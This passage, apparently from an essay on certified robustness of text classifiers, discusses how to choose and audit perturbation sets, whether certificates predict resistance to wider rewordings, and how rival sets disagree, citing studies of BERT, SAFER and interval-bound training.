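The builder could fix the set before training the model and publish the date. That would prevent anyone from deleting "shoddy" after a failed proof. But the builder could still start with an easy set, and a standard set can become easier with use. Researchers have trained and tested models on lists of eight neighbours since 2019, so they already know which methods do well on them.

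Publishing the members helps others judge the choice. A set of 10^31 texts is too large to publish, but a builder can publish the lists that generate it or, for a box, a program that checks whether a sentence is inside. But attackers can use this information too. Bouri and Saoud complain that most certified defences unrealistically assume they know the attacker's synonyms, and a published list makes this worse by showing an attacker which synonyms the certificate leaves out. A builder who fears this could show the lists to an auditor instead.

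Outsiders could then audit a sample. But if they draw texts at random and ask readers about them, the smallest sets do best, because a set that contains only the original review always passes. Padding a set also improves its result. If one of nine words at some position is a bad substitute, about 11% of the texts contain it, and adding 91 trivial respellings at that position reduces this to 1%. The auditors should therefore also read the word lists, and write their own rewordings to see how many the set includes.

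Reporting results over several perturbation sets makes it harder to benefit from choosing a convenient one. A builder could report certified accuracy with two, four, eight and sixteen neighbours per word, and readers could look up the figure for the set they consider reasonable. But all four sets would leave out changes in word order, so at least one reported set should come from a different source.

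The audit and the certificates can also be combined in one figure, the share of outsiders' rewordings that a certificate covers. Suppose 85% of reviews get certificates with a small set that contains only 4% of the rewordings, while 70% get them with a larger set that contains 30%. If certification is independent of whether the set contains a rewording, certificates cover about 3% of the rewordings with the small set and 21% with the larger one. A set can no longer score well just by being small, because one with only the original review would score zero.

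This is close to generalisability as *NLP Verification* uses it, since the paper applies that measure to verified regions, but it differs in who supplies the rewordings. The paper generates them by program and assumes that they keep the meaning and the class. The example "How many years will I be contagious?" shows that this assumption is not always safe.

### Whether certificates predict wider resistance

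For Carnap, a fruitful concept lets people formulate many universal statements. A certificate is a universal statement, but it concerns one text and one classifier, so it is more like a single thermometer reading than a law about heat. A perturbation set would be fruitful in a stronger sense if classifiers certified on it also resisted rewordings outside it.

Bouri and Saoud's comparison gives encouraging but ambiguous results. An ordinary CNN got 89.7% of film reviews right, but no more than 2.6% under any of three attacks. A CNN trained with interval bounds on neighbour lists fell only from 81.7% to 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9%, even though two of the attacks take their synonyms from dictionaries. Such close agreement would be surprising if the attacks had used different words. The paper describes a limit of eight neighbours per word without making clear whether the attacks had to obey it. If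 they did, the result shows only that the model resists changes inside the set.

The results for BERT suggest that protection doesn't reliably extend further. Under attack by TextFooler, BERT had 10.3% accuracy without a defense and about the same with SAFER, so certificates on SAFER's lists didn't help against this attack. Bouri and Saoud's method did best in that comparison, perhaps because its training penalty doesn't use a synonym list and so carries over better to new words. However, Bouri and Saoud ran this test themselves, and accuracy under attack doesn't measure whether a network has also become less sensitive to words that matter. Chen and colleagues found that SAFER's training had this side effect when they tested it with antonyms.

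La Malfa and Kwiatkowska looked for wider benefits and found few. They compared networks trained with interval bounds to ordinary ones on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm, using two types of network and two collections of sentences for each. Four of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, with interval training better in one and worse in three. But each number in a word's vector could change by at most 0.01, in a space about 3.17 across, so most of the regions probably contained no other word. The experiment shows that robustness over nearly empty sets doesn't transfer, but not whether robustness over fuller ones would.

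In La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's tests, BERT, which had no certificates, classified 79% of the negated template sentences correctly, compared with 40% to 48% for the small networks, although all the models scored about 90% on the ordinary test. They suspect that BERT's extensive training on unlabelled text made the difference. Current language models are far more capable than BERT and would probably handle most of these sentences. An uncertified large model may therefore resist ordinary rewording better than a small certified one.

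Recent work on large language models doesn't show whether certificates would add anything to this. *CluCERT* certifies verdicts against changes to a limited number of words, but a free paraphrase can change nearly every word. The attacks in *DecisionRobust* test a wider range of edits, but on models without certificates.

A more direct experiment would use one classifier and ask people to reword reviews with and without a certificate. If rewording changed the verdict less often for certified reviews than for uncertified ones that the classifier had judged with equal confidence, the certificates would carry information about texts outside the perturbation set. Matching the reviews by confidence matters because confident verdicts are probably harder to change anyway, and a builder can check a classifier's confidence without proving anything.

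### Rival sets that do not agree

Church, Kleene and Turing showed that their definitions of calculability picked out the same functions, but the rival perturbation sets do not agree in this way. For "the movie was good", a neighbour list might supply "the film was good", and a generator might supply "I enjoyed the movie". The rule of negation supplies "it is false that the movie is good", which should receive the opposite verdict. The encoder determines which of these sentences fall inside a box.

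Some perturbation sets contain others. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska prove that if a classifier is constant over a region of vectors, it is constant over all the real words in that region, and that the converse is false. But this result only relates a region to the words inside it, and doesn't show that people who start from dictionaries, encoders or grammar will arrive at the same set. The boundary of "harmless rewording" seems to depend on where one starts and what one wants it for, which makes it more like "fish" than like "effective method" in this respect.

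Several explicata of one concept can coexist, so a builder could keep a word list to block a known spam program, a box to recognise unforeseen questions about whether a chatbot is human, and templates to find constructions that the classifier misreads. The builder should report each result with the name of the perturbation set used.
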